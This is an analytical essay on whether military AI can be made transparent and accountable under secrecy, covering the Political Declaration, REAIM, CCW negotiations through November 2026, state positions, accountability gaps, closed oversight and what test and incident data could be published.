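# Can military AI be made transparent and accountable despite classification and secrecy?

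## What militaries keep secret and what states have agreed to disclose

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. Two uses raise most of the legal problems. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. The Pentagon's Maven programme, for example, detects possible targets and proposes them to military staff. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both, so commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions in attack, whatever software they use.

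Whether a given system lets them do that depends on facts such as how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and how long an officer looks at a suggested target before approving it. Armed forces hold this information and classify much of it, so only people with a security clearance may see it, because its release could harm national security. This concern is serious, since an enemy who learned where a targeting model fails could use those failures to avoid detection. But classification also keeps the facts from the parliament that pays for the system and from the family whose house it identified as a target.

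Transparency means giving information to a specified audience. Accountability requires an identified person or state to explain what happened, someone else to be able to judge it, and consequences to follow. A government can provide one without the other. For example, it can publish a good AI policy but never discipline anyone under it, or court-martial an officer in a closed trial and publish nothing.

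### What kind of information, and for whom

Three kinds of information matter here. Policies are the rules a military sets itself, such as who may approve a strike that software has proposed. Testing standards are the methods and pass marks it uses to judge whether a system is fit for a defined use. A system's actual score is a test result, and an enemy can learn much more from it than from the pass mark. Incident data are the records of failures, near misses and harm. Five audiences might want any of these, for different reasons.

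| Audience | Policies | Testing standards | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The published rules | The pass mark in general terms | Totals and summaries |
| Other states | How far a rival or ally will let machines go | Methods they can compare with their own | Word that a strike was a malfunction |
| Legislatures | Whether practice follows the law | Whether the system passed before purchase | Closed briefings on failures |
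| Auditors | A yardstick to audit against | Full methods, with the raw results | Logs and investigation files |
| Victims | The rules that governed one strike | Whether the system was fit for that use | What happened, and who answers for it |

A government that publishes its AI principles has filled only one of the fifteen cells, but it can truthfully call itself transparent. An auditor needs access to nearly all the information but doesn't need to publish it. A victim needs very little engineering detail, but it must be about the specific incident that harmed them. A demand for transparency is hard to grant, or even to refuse, unless it specifies who should receive the information.

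### Secrecy and opacity

Officials who classify a test report can later declassify it, but declassification does not remove technical opacity, which is a property of the model itself. A modern image classifier computes its output using millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer wrote a rule such as "this outline plus this heat signature means a launcher". Even if a state published all of those numbers, readers would still struggle to tell why the model flagged a certain building, whether or not they had security clearance.

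Declassifying a model therefore does not reveal how it reasons, and armed forces can keep even a perfectly explainable model secret. But secrecy and opacity make each other worse. When engineers cannot explain how a model reasons, the evidence that it works has to come from its test scores and its record in use, which are also what armed forces have most reason to guard.

Sometimes there is nothing to disclose because nobody kept a record. This problem came up in Geneva in September 2026, when diplomats were negotiating a text on autonomous weapons. The draft called for systems to be "traceable", and delegations disagreed over what that meant. According to an automatic transcript of the 2 September session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate took the term to mean being able to work out afterwards how a system was built,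 what data went into it and what "decision logic" produced an output. The delegate considered this so close to explainability that the text would be clearer without the extra word. Utrecht University, an observer, wanted traceability to have a separate meaning and proposed that states should "retain records such as operational logs" in enough detail to recount and review how a weapon had functioned.

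A log can preserve what a system put out and when, which is often what an investigator needs first, though it will not explain how the model works. If a state never kept a log, it will have no such record to declassify later.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. It is non-binding and covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its core is a list of ten measures, lettered A to J.

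Under measure F, which covers documentation, states should develop military AI so that its methods, data, design and paperwork are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The word "transparent" appears nowhere else in the text. The audience here is the armed force itself, which is missing from the table above. Internal auditing has some value, because a military whose own engineers cannot audit a contractor's product cannot account for it to anybody else. But endorsing states have promised nothing under measure F to a legislature or an outside auditor.

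The measures on testing and failure also require no disclosure. Under measure I, states should put their systems through "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and across the whole life cycle. The measure sets no passing standard and does not ask states to publish one. Measure J calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require states to report such behaviour.

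One of the declaration's pledges does involve disclosure to outsiders. Endorsing states will make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". How much this requires depends on how "appropriate" is read. The declaration sets no reporting format or deadline, and it names no body to judge whether a release is good enough. Going by the wording, a press release would satisfy the pledge as well as a detailed annual report would. The follow-up that endorsers have advertised is mostly among themselves, so it offers transparency to friendly states. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the listing for a side event at the UN, describes expert-level exchanges, shared best practice and capacity-building.

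Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. In November 2023 the State Department announced that 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). The department's list had reached 58 states by the end of 2024.

The declaration's standing has been less clear since the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. Vergun's article stayed on an Air Force Reserve website whose managers had reviewed and removed content to match the president's executive orders, but that doesn't establish that the administration still supports the declaration. A better clue is that the United States declined in February 2026 to sign a separate text on many of the same issues.

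### The REAIM summits

That text came out of REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society. Each summit has produced a non-binding document. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a Call to Action. In Seoul in 2024, around 60 endorsed a Blueprint for Action, including the United States but not China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the Pathways to Action, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026).

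States may be withholding support because the commitments have become more specific. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several attendees also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. Both explanations are plausible, and one summit is not enough to tell how much each mattered. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones limited. He was talking about restrictions in general, but the same worry applies to disclosure.

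The 28 paragraphs that the REAIM signatories agreed are more detailed than the Political Declaration and indicate who is to see what. The recommendations have separate headings for the national level, the international level, and engagement with industry, academia and civil society. Under the national heading, paragraph 18 is a recommendation to "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", with mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned. Paragraph 15 covers testing, including certification where appropriate, and ties each system to the defined uses for which a military has tested it. Paragraph 20 adds digital forensics and clear processes for after-action reviews and investigations. A military that did all this would have most of the information that an auditor or a court could want.

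Very little of this information is meant to be shared with other states. Paragraph 23a, under the international heading, invites states to share "appropriate information" on national policies, principles, governance structures and oversight arrangements, as well as their frameworks and methods for legal reviews and risk assessment. All of this is voluntary and applies "where consistent with national security". The list does not include test results or incident data, so a state could follow the paragraph fully and explain exactly how it reviews weapons without disclosing whether any had ever failed a review.

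Paragraph 23b softens this a little by encouraging the exchange of "lessons learned and good practices" through seminars, workshops and exercises. A willing signatory could share the substance of an accident as a lesson, but the receiving state would have only the sender's conclusion, with no record to check it against.

The signatories committed to avoiding "accountability gaps", in which a system causes unlawful harm and no person meets the legal conditions for blame. They named no role for parliaments and made no provision for informing victims. They included civil society as a partner in research and policy, but not as a recipient of records.

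### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The third set of talks is the only one that could end in binding law. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including Russia, China and the United States, which decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty.

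The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December, is narrower in scope than REAIM. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This excludes software that only recommends targets to a person, however quickly the person approves them.

The December draft dealt with all three kinds of information. It said states should conduct legal reviews of these weapons to check whether international law would prohibit their use. It encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" in such reviews voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". It also said states should test the weapons in realistic simulations of operational use, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and cannot do, but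 it did not provide for sharing results or pass marks. The wording on incidents was stronger. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law.

The reports would be internal, and the draft named no outside recipient for them. The paragraph also covered only incidents involving a possible violation. A malfunction that happened to hit an empty field might therefore fall outside it, even though a safety engineer would want to hear about that malfunction first.

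The national-security proviso dates back to at least 2020, when the United States used the same wording in its statement to the group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020). It proposed that states share good practice in weapons reviews or, where appropriate, "legal reviews of particular weapons". On one reading, this went further than the 2025 draft, because a review of a particular weapon reveals something about that weapon, which a description of review practice need not do.

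When delegations discussed the text on 2 September 2026, hardly any speakers disputed the value of legal reviews. They differed over how firm the duty to conduct them should be and what states should disclose about them. Britain was willing to keep the duty close to existing law, and argued that the paragraph's real value lay in the voluntary exchange of practice, which could build states' confidence in one another's standards. Ukraine wanted to keep the review obligation, and pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires its parties to conduct reviews, have effective procedures, while some parties have none.

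Türkiye took one of the more guarded positions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said for the record on 4 September that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations. She added that nothing in the report obliged a state to hand over source code, training data or "proprietary technologies". Türkiye was ruling out a requirement that the December draft had not contained.

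States disagreed more sharply about incidents. Peru could accept dropping the word "internal" and referring only to "effective mechanisms". Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Mozambique preferred to let each state determine its own arrangements. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then shortened the text. Introducing his revised draft on 3 September, he said that paragraph 46, which judging by the numbering was the one on investigating incidents, now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the United Nations transcript. The revision gave less detail about what a state owes when something goes wrong. The chair's stated reason was respect for internal affairs, and he did not mention military secrets.

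States also argued over opacity. The December draft did not name predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability, but by July the chair had a paragraph requiring all four. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the paragraph essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), because together with a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, it puts into practice the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep such language, while France, Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The qualifier is defensible because no complex system is perfectly predictable, but under this text the state that owns the weapon would normally judge what is adequate.

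The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described it as "significantly watered down", while noting record support for negotiating binding rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records reactions at a preparatory meeting the following week, which broadly show the main positions. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide its own forms of human control. Britain asked for a new mandate that could keep broad support. China welcomed the report and backed further rule-making inside the Convention.

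Ahead of the November review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons, with a draft protocol due in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding text (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

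Under a consensus rule, support from 98 states is not enough. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reported that there was no specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. It therefore remains open until 2028 whether states will have to tell one another even how they review these weapons, and any one of the 128 parties can still block an agreement.

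## Three positions: secrecy first, public disclosure and closed oversight

The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons. Governments set out their views on the rest of military AI in spring 2025, after the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect them. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025) prints replies from 31 states, the European Union, the Red Cross, campaigners and researchers. It contains no reply from the United States, so this section takes the US position from statements the country made at the UN later that year.

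Almost all of these governments defend secrecy for what it protects, such as surprise in battle and the freedom to run their own armed forces. Those who put secrecy first want each state to decide alone what it releases. Advocates of public disclosure want states to publish at least their rules, their review procedures and a record of the harm done. Under closed oversight, the material stays classified, but outsiders with security clearances examine it and may publish a summary.

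### Secrecy first

The most practical argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help an enemy deceive military AI. If a test report records that an image classifier misses rocket launchers under a certain kind of netting, an enemy who reads it will buy that netting, and the military must then collect new images, retrain the model and test it again. In its reply to the United Nations, Ukraine warned that military AI is becoming more vulnerable to interference meant to stop it selecting targets properly, and Britain mentioned adversaries who might poison data sources or corrupt hardware in the supply chain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants tighter safeguards, but its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* also lists "deliberate deception techniques by adversaries" among the reasons why reliable data are scarce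 in war.

Officials also worry about combinations of details that look harmless separately. If one document names the sensor, another the supplier and a third the weather in which the system may operate, an analyst can work out a weakness that nobody published. That is a reason to classify a whole programme, including its routine details.

The argument for secrecy is strong for test scores and failure conditions but much weaker for policies, because knowing which officer must approve a strike doesn't help an enemy hide a launcher. An enemy under fire also learns a good deal from what gets hit. Defenders of secrecy can answer that the enemy loses launchers when it learns this way but not when it reads published details, and that only people who know the system can tell which details are safe to release.

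Another argument is that rivals may not match a state's restraint. Lithuania, which borders Russia and Belarus, told the United Nations that states should avoid excessive restrictions on military AI, "especially if irresponsible States refuse to accept any such constraints". According to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), governments also worry that even agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons could restrict their forces on the battlefield.

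Both statements are about limits on use. They apply only partly to disclosure, because publishing a rule does not itself restrict the use of a weapon. But a state that publishes information when its rival publishes nothing gives information away and gets none back. Japan, whose neighbours include China, Russia and North Korea, still told the United Nations that transparency is an important confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step that makes states less likely to misread each other. A sceptic would say that a published policy builds little confidence when nobody can check whether the army follows it.

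The argument governments make most loudly is about sovereignty. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered in October, rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a UN committee approved two resolutions on military AI the following month, despite opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States' *Explanation of vote* said that one of the resolutions risked leading to central control over the country's "warfighters", and called any UN attempt to settle how AI develops "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

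This is an objection to being governed from outside, and it leaves open what a government should choose to publish. In the same statement, the United States calls itself the "gold standard" for military AI because its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles. That claim relies on publication, since other states can check it only against the documents that Washington releases.

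Russia, which wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, went further and told the United Nations that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" have no legal bearing and only politicise the discussion. It did favour exchanging information on how states apply the guidelines that CCW parties agreed in 2019, and called this a way of "enhancing transparency". Other states also want to protect their sovereignty. Egypt wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, yet it warned against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms".

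### China's official position

China's papers are friendlier in tone. Its reply to the United Nations calls for an "open, fair and effective" governance framework and says countries should follow "the principles of openness and inclusiveness". In context, openness refers to who may join the talks and how the talks should proceed. China also proposes a system for testing and assessing AI, with stricter management for some categories than for others, but each country would write its own rules "based on their national conditions". It does not offer to publish test methods, legal reviews or incidents.

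China cites two documents of its own, a position paper from 2021 and the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Both are statements of principle. They commit Beijing in public to keeping weapons under human control and ask the major powers not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI. Japan's reply, by comparison, summarises a defence ministry policy, published in 2024, that names seven priority uses of AI, the first being to detect and identify targets.

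Chinese officials have long argued about nuclear weapons that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and the AI papers fit that pattern. The argument has merit, because displaying capabilities helps a military that is ahead deter attack but exposes the weaknesses of one that is behind. However, China also asks states to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations", and a statement of principle would do little to help a rival work out whether a drone attacked on orders or malfunctioned.

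### The European Union's military exemption

The EU has written the sovereignty argument into law. Article 2(3) of its 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states alone and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force.

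The first reason is hard to dispute under EU law. The second is weaker on transparency. The Act requires technical documentation, automatic logs and reports of serious incidents to the authorities for high-risk civilian systems. The exemption removes these duties for military systems and leaves armies to humanitarian law, which governs the attack itself but mostly lacks comparable record-keeping requirements.

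Systems with both civilian and military uses complicate this further. A company can sell the same object-recognition model to a port authority and an artillery brigade. Under the recital, a system sold for both purposes must comply with the Act, and so must a military system later used for policing or humanitarian work. But the brigade's own use stays exempt, even though a mistake there could kill someone. In the United Nations report, the Secretary-General wrote that the ease of repurposing AI "presents challenges for oversight, transparency and accountability". Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, names dual use as one of three pressing issues in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

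A defender of the exemption would say that it sensibly depends on a system's purpose, because a port and a battlefield need different safety rules. That is a fair argument for separate military rules, but the Act does not require member states to write any.

### Public disclosure and the weapons review

The legal case for disclosure starts from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

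AI complicates these reviews because software influences attacks without being a weapon, and because it changes over time. The ICRC holds that states must review decision-support systems that are part of a weapon or of the process in which soldiers use one. Reviewers should examine people as well as code, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output when other information contradicts it. States must update the review whenever someone uses the system in a new way or changes its function or effects. A model that engineers retrain every few weeks could therefore need many reviews.

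Each state conducts its own review, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. Specialists usually count about twenty states known to have a standing review procedure, and fewer have published theirs. Outsiders cannot distinguish a careful secret review from no review. Lawyers who favour disclosure therefore begin with a modest request that would not reveal to an enemy where a sensor fails. They ask states to publish how they review weapons: who sits on the panel, at what stage its members see the system, and whether they can stop a purchase.

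Switzerland's reply to the United Nations may contain a better argument for publication, though Switzerland did not present it as one. The Swiss warned that permissive readings of the law, such as a broader definition of a lawful target or a higher threshold for acceptable civilian harm, could be built into a system's design or training data. The system would then apply those readings in every attack it supported. A state that has decided its software may treat a certain class of people as fighters has taken a legal position, and citizens and other states have a strong interest in knowing what that position is.

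Defenders of secrecy have two decent replies. First, a state can publish an excellent procedure and ignore it, so somebody also has to compare the procedure with the practice. Second, a legal adviser who expects to see her opinion in a newspaper may write a blander one. Publishing the procedure and the outcome while keeping the advice confidential would address that problem. Even the ICRC does not ask for publication. It wants developers to record the limits of their testing, including whether they tested only in simulation, but it wants that record to go to the system's users.

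Campaigners ask for more, though disclosure is seldom their main demand. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, told the United Nations that it wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, and further legal instruments if they are needed for other military AI. It called the principles states have adopted so far "too weak and vague" and asked governments to examine the harm existing tools have done. It sees little difference between a strike by an autonomous weapon and one that a person has only nominally approved. Human Rights Watch has also sought a treaty for more than a decade.

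The most specific proposals on transparency come from the campaign's Youth Network, in the same United Nations report. It wants extensive documentation of how algorithms reach decisions and how militaries test them, clear structures for reporting incidents, and regular audits by independent bodies. States have not agreed to anything like this. After the November 2026 review conference, the Associated Press quoted Stop Killer Robots lamenting a "watered-down mandate". The objection that other states would not match one state's restraint is strongest here, because the governments that least need auditing would be the most likely to admit auditors. Campaigners can answer that a treaty norm puts some pressure even on states that don't join, but that would take years.

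### The accountability gap

These demands reflect a worry that AI could cause unlawful deaths for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known form in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considered who that could be when a weapon chooses its own targets in ways its makers cannot predict. The designers may have warned the military about the weapon's errors, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would mean nothing. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

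Human Rights Watch turned this into a legal argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report is about fully autonomous weapons, but the steps of its argument also help with decision-support systems.

War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an operator who switches on a weapon honestly believing it will hit soldiers does not intend to kill civilians. When operators use a decision-support system, they do approve the target, so there is a human decision to examine, but an honest and reasonable mistake is usually a defence. AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, warned the United Nations that the human role can shrink to "box-checking", and it is unclear how much blame an operator in that role deserves.

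A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so on Human Rights Watch's reading this rule may not apply to its actions. A commander who deploys a weapon in order to kill civilians is clearly guilty directly, for his own crime.

Developers work far from the battlefield and rarely intend any particular strike. Victims could try to sue them for a defective product, but American law gives military contractors considerable protection, and a family in a war zone would struggle to bring the case or prove the defect.

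In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepted that an autonomous weapon could cause something like a war crime without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed a law of "war torts" that would make states liable for such serious violations, much as a company can owe damages for an accident that was not a crime.

Critics reply that existing law already provides most of the accountability needed. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it liable for compensation if the case demands it, whether or not any individual is guilty. Russia told the United Nations that responsibility lies with the official who assigns the system its task and orders its use, and that this official must understand how it works. The ICRC likewise insists that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable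 for that decision. On this view, a commander who fields a system without understanding it, or knowing that it has failed its tests, may be reckless, and in some legal systems recklessness is enough for a conviction.

This reply is persuasive as a reading of the law, and in principle it closes much of the gap. But applying it to a real strike requires evidence. Humanitarian law judges an attack largely by what the attackers knew or could reasonably have found out at the time, so a destroyed house with a family inside does not by itself prove a violation.

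| Who might answer | What an investigator must show | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knew, or plainly should have seen, that the target was civilian | What was on the screen, and the time spent on it |
| Commander | Had reason to expect unlawful strikes and let them continue | Test limits given to users, earlier incident reports |
| Developer | Hid or carelessly missed a defect | Raw test results, the model's version history |
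| State | Its forces broke the rules on attack, whoever was to blame | The strike file and the after-action review |

The military under investigation, or its contractor, holds every record in the right-hand column. If nobody kept those records, or if they never reach an investigator, the laws on state responsibility and command responsibility remain valid but nobody can apply them. Russia's position has the same weakness, because it makes one official responsible while keeping traceability, which would help a court to judge that official, out of the discussion.

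AI could make oversight easier. Some states suggested to the United Nations that it could help investigate civilian casualties, and software can log a decision more exactly than a tired officer will remember it. But the log helps oversight only if someone outside the chain of command can read it.

### Closed oversight

Closed oversight rests on the idea that the people who check military AI do not have to be the public. An auditor with a security clearance can read the raw test results, replay the logs of a strike and ask the engineers why the model's error rate doubled after an update. Before releasing the same information to the public, officials would remove whatever might help an enemy, probably including the error rate. Because a military can safely tell less to a wider audience, a few well-informed reviewers may achieve more than a poorly informed public.

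Another argument for closed oversight is that it encourages candour. An operator who nearly approved a strike on an ambulance is more likely to report it to a confidential inspector than to a public register. Such near misses may be the most useful incident data, because they reveal a fault before it has killed anyone.

Closed oversight already works in related fields. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can enter sensitive sites through "managed access", which lets the host cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of parliament, reads secret material and publishes reports with asterisks in place of removed passages. Neither body was designed for software that changes every month, but both show that governments will sometimes give people they do not command access to secret sites or material.

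Few replies to the United Nations make this case in full. Israel wants senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems, and South Korea reported that its defence ministry had set up a top-level data and AI committee. In both arrangements, the ministry that buys the system also supervises it. The independent auditors proposed by the Youth Network come closer, but they would be accountable under a treaty.

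Critics of closed oversight object that reviewers depend on the military they are reviewing, which decides who gets a clearance and often which files they see. A reviewer who finds something terrible may be unable to tell anyone who could act on it. Critics add that a secret finding does not help the victims, who may never learn that an inquiry took place. Supporters answer that the law can fix much of this by giving reviewers a right to documents, their own technical staff and the power to publish findings without the sensitive detail. Whether reviewers get these powers and use them is mostly an empirical question.

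The dispute between secrecy and publication also depends on the factual question of which policies, testing standards and incident data would help an enemy. If most of them would not, the case for withholding them is weak. For whatever must stay secret, the remaining issue is whether people inside the system can enforce accountability.

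## Can policies, test standards and incident data be shared without helping an enemy?

The risk of sharing is easiest to assess for policies, because Britain, France and NATO have already published some of theirs and anyone can check whether that did any harm. It is harder to assess for test results and incident records because armed forces release few of them.

### Published policies

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles and states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The ministry rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it accepts that this involvement can consist of setting a weapon's operating limits beforehand. Its example is a ship facing hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire before a sailor could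 react. Britain could therefore field a weapon that picks its own targets after activation without breaking its assurance, even though many people would call that weapon autonomous.

Outsiders can work this out from the text. They can't check whether Britain has any weapon that crosses the line it drew.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, turned the principles into instructions. A project with a "severe" or "critical" ethical risk needs approval from the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases from ministers. Each major part of the ministry must send that official a yearly statement of assurance, backed by evidence an auditor could check. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed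 it.

The public version does not show which systems have met these rules. The ministry declines to list them because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is. Officials also removed references to internal rules. A companion volume with a toolkit for assessing ethical risk was still closed to the public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page produced with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory. In a cover note, officials concede that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state" that some teams cannot yet reach.

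A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the ministry's progress. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the nuclear warhead maker AWE, had each named a senior officer for responsible AI, but the ministry considered its implementation to be at a "formative stage". These officers make sure that procedures exist but do not test or certify systems. The public gets a summary of their yearly statements without the underlying evidence.

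Publishing too little can also do harm. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the relevant part of JSP 936. Companies develop much of Britain's military AI on their own initiative, so they may spend heavily on a product that the ministry cannot lawfully use. More guidance on what the law requires would help them and reveal little to an enemy.

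France has published advice from its Defence Ethics Committee, which the French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2019) created to make recommendations but not decisions. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) distinguishes fully autonomous weapons from partially autonomous ones that remain under human control. One member explained in War on the Rocks that the committee found the first kind ethically unacceptable and the second potentially acceptable under certain conditions.

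The ministry responded by condemning any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. According to the trade publication ActuIA, it defined these as systems that can change their own rules for using lethal force beyond the framework first set for them. That definition is narrow too, and might well exclude a drone that selected targets under fixed rules. Outsiders can at least see that the advice reached diplomacy, because France (2021) based its proposals for the CCW talks on the committee's recommendations. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) gives them nine principles and twelve recommendations to compare with later French policy, though publication alone does not show that the ministry adopted any of them.

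NATO has contributed less. In 2021 it published a summary of its AI strategy with six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability, and it revised the strategy in 2024. The principle on responsibility calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. It would be difficult to prove that anyone had breached that, and easier to show that a product had failed a certification standard. NATO asked its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to write such a standard and originally expected it by the end of 2023, but in November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described it as under development.

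No government seems to have shown publicly that any of these documents helped an enemy. Such evidence might be secret, so its absence doesn't prove the documents were harmless. But Britain published more detail in 2024 and again in 2025, which seems unlikely if the 2022 policy had done serious damage, and the ministry credits JSP 936 with helping companies understand what it wants. Some rules should stay secret. If a policy stated that an operator must watch a target for thirty seconds before approving a strike, an enemy could plan to move every twenty seconds. Governments can withhold such timings and still publish who approves a system and what evidence that person needs.

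### Testing methods, pass marks and results

JSP 936 shows how much of a testing method a military can publish. Developers must keep three sets of data separate: one to train the model, one to check when it has learned enough, and one that a separate team uses to verify its performance. Testers must cover the whole range of conditions the system is meant for, including the edges, and show that it behaves safely outside that range. After an update, they must retest old abilities as well as new ones, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. The Pentagon's guidance also covers metrics specific to AI and ways to describe operating conditions, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). An enemy could learn from these documents how thoroughly systems are supposed to be tested, but not where any particular system fails.

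The British directive requires clear performance targets but gives no numbers. A single number would make little sense, since a spare-parts planner and a target recogniser need different ones. The closest thing to a public minimum standard is the suggestion that a system replacing an existing method might have to perform at least as well overall as that method.

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's target-detection programme, did so about 60% of the time. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as snow. Engineers have had more than two years to change the models, so these figures are not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy today.

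At the time, an enemy would have found the figure for bad conditions the most useful, because it gave them a reason to move vehicles when it snowed, but most armies already knew that snow makes vehicles harder to spot. From the overall figure, an enemy would have learned that Maven often failed, but not how to make it fail. Publishing a breakdown by sensor, vehicle and type of camouflage would have been far more dangerous.

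A legislator could have learned more from the same numbers, which showed that the software was less accurate than the people it was assisting. The case for using it therefore had to rest on speed or scale, and the human check mattered a great deal. On accuracy alone, Maven would have failed a British-style requirement to do at least as well as the existing method. Legislators also had good reason, given the figures, to ask whether anyone was using the software in snow.

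But accuracy figures like these don't show how often the software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a tank, which matters greatly to civilians. Suppose a system looks at 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are tanks, and finds 60% of the tanks, or 30. If it also mistakes 5% of the other 950 vehicles for tanks (an invented rate), it will flag about 48 of those too, and fewer than four in ten of the vehicles it flags will be tanks. With a rate of 0.5%, about six in seven would be tanks, but a legislator who knows only the 60% figure could not tell the two systems apart.

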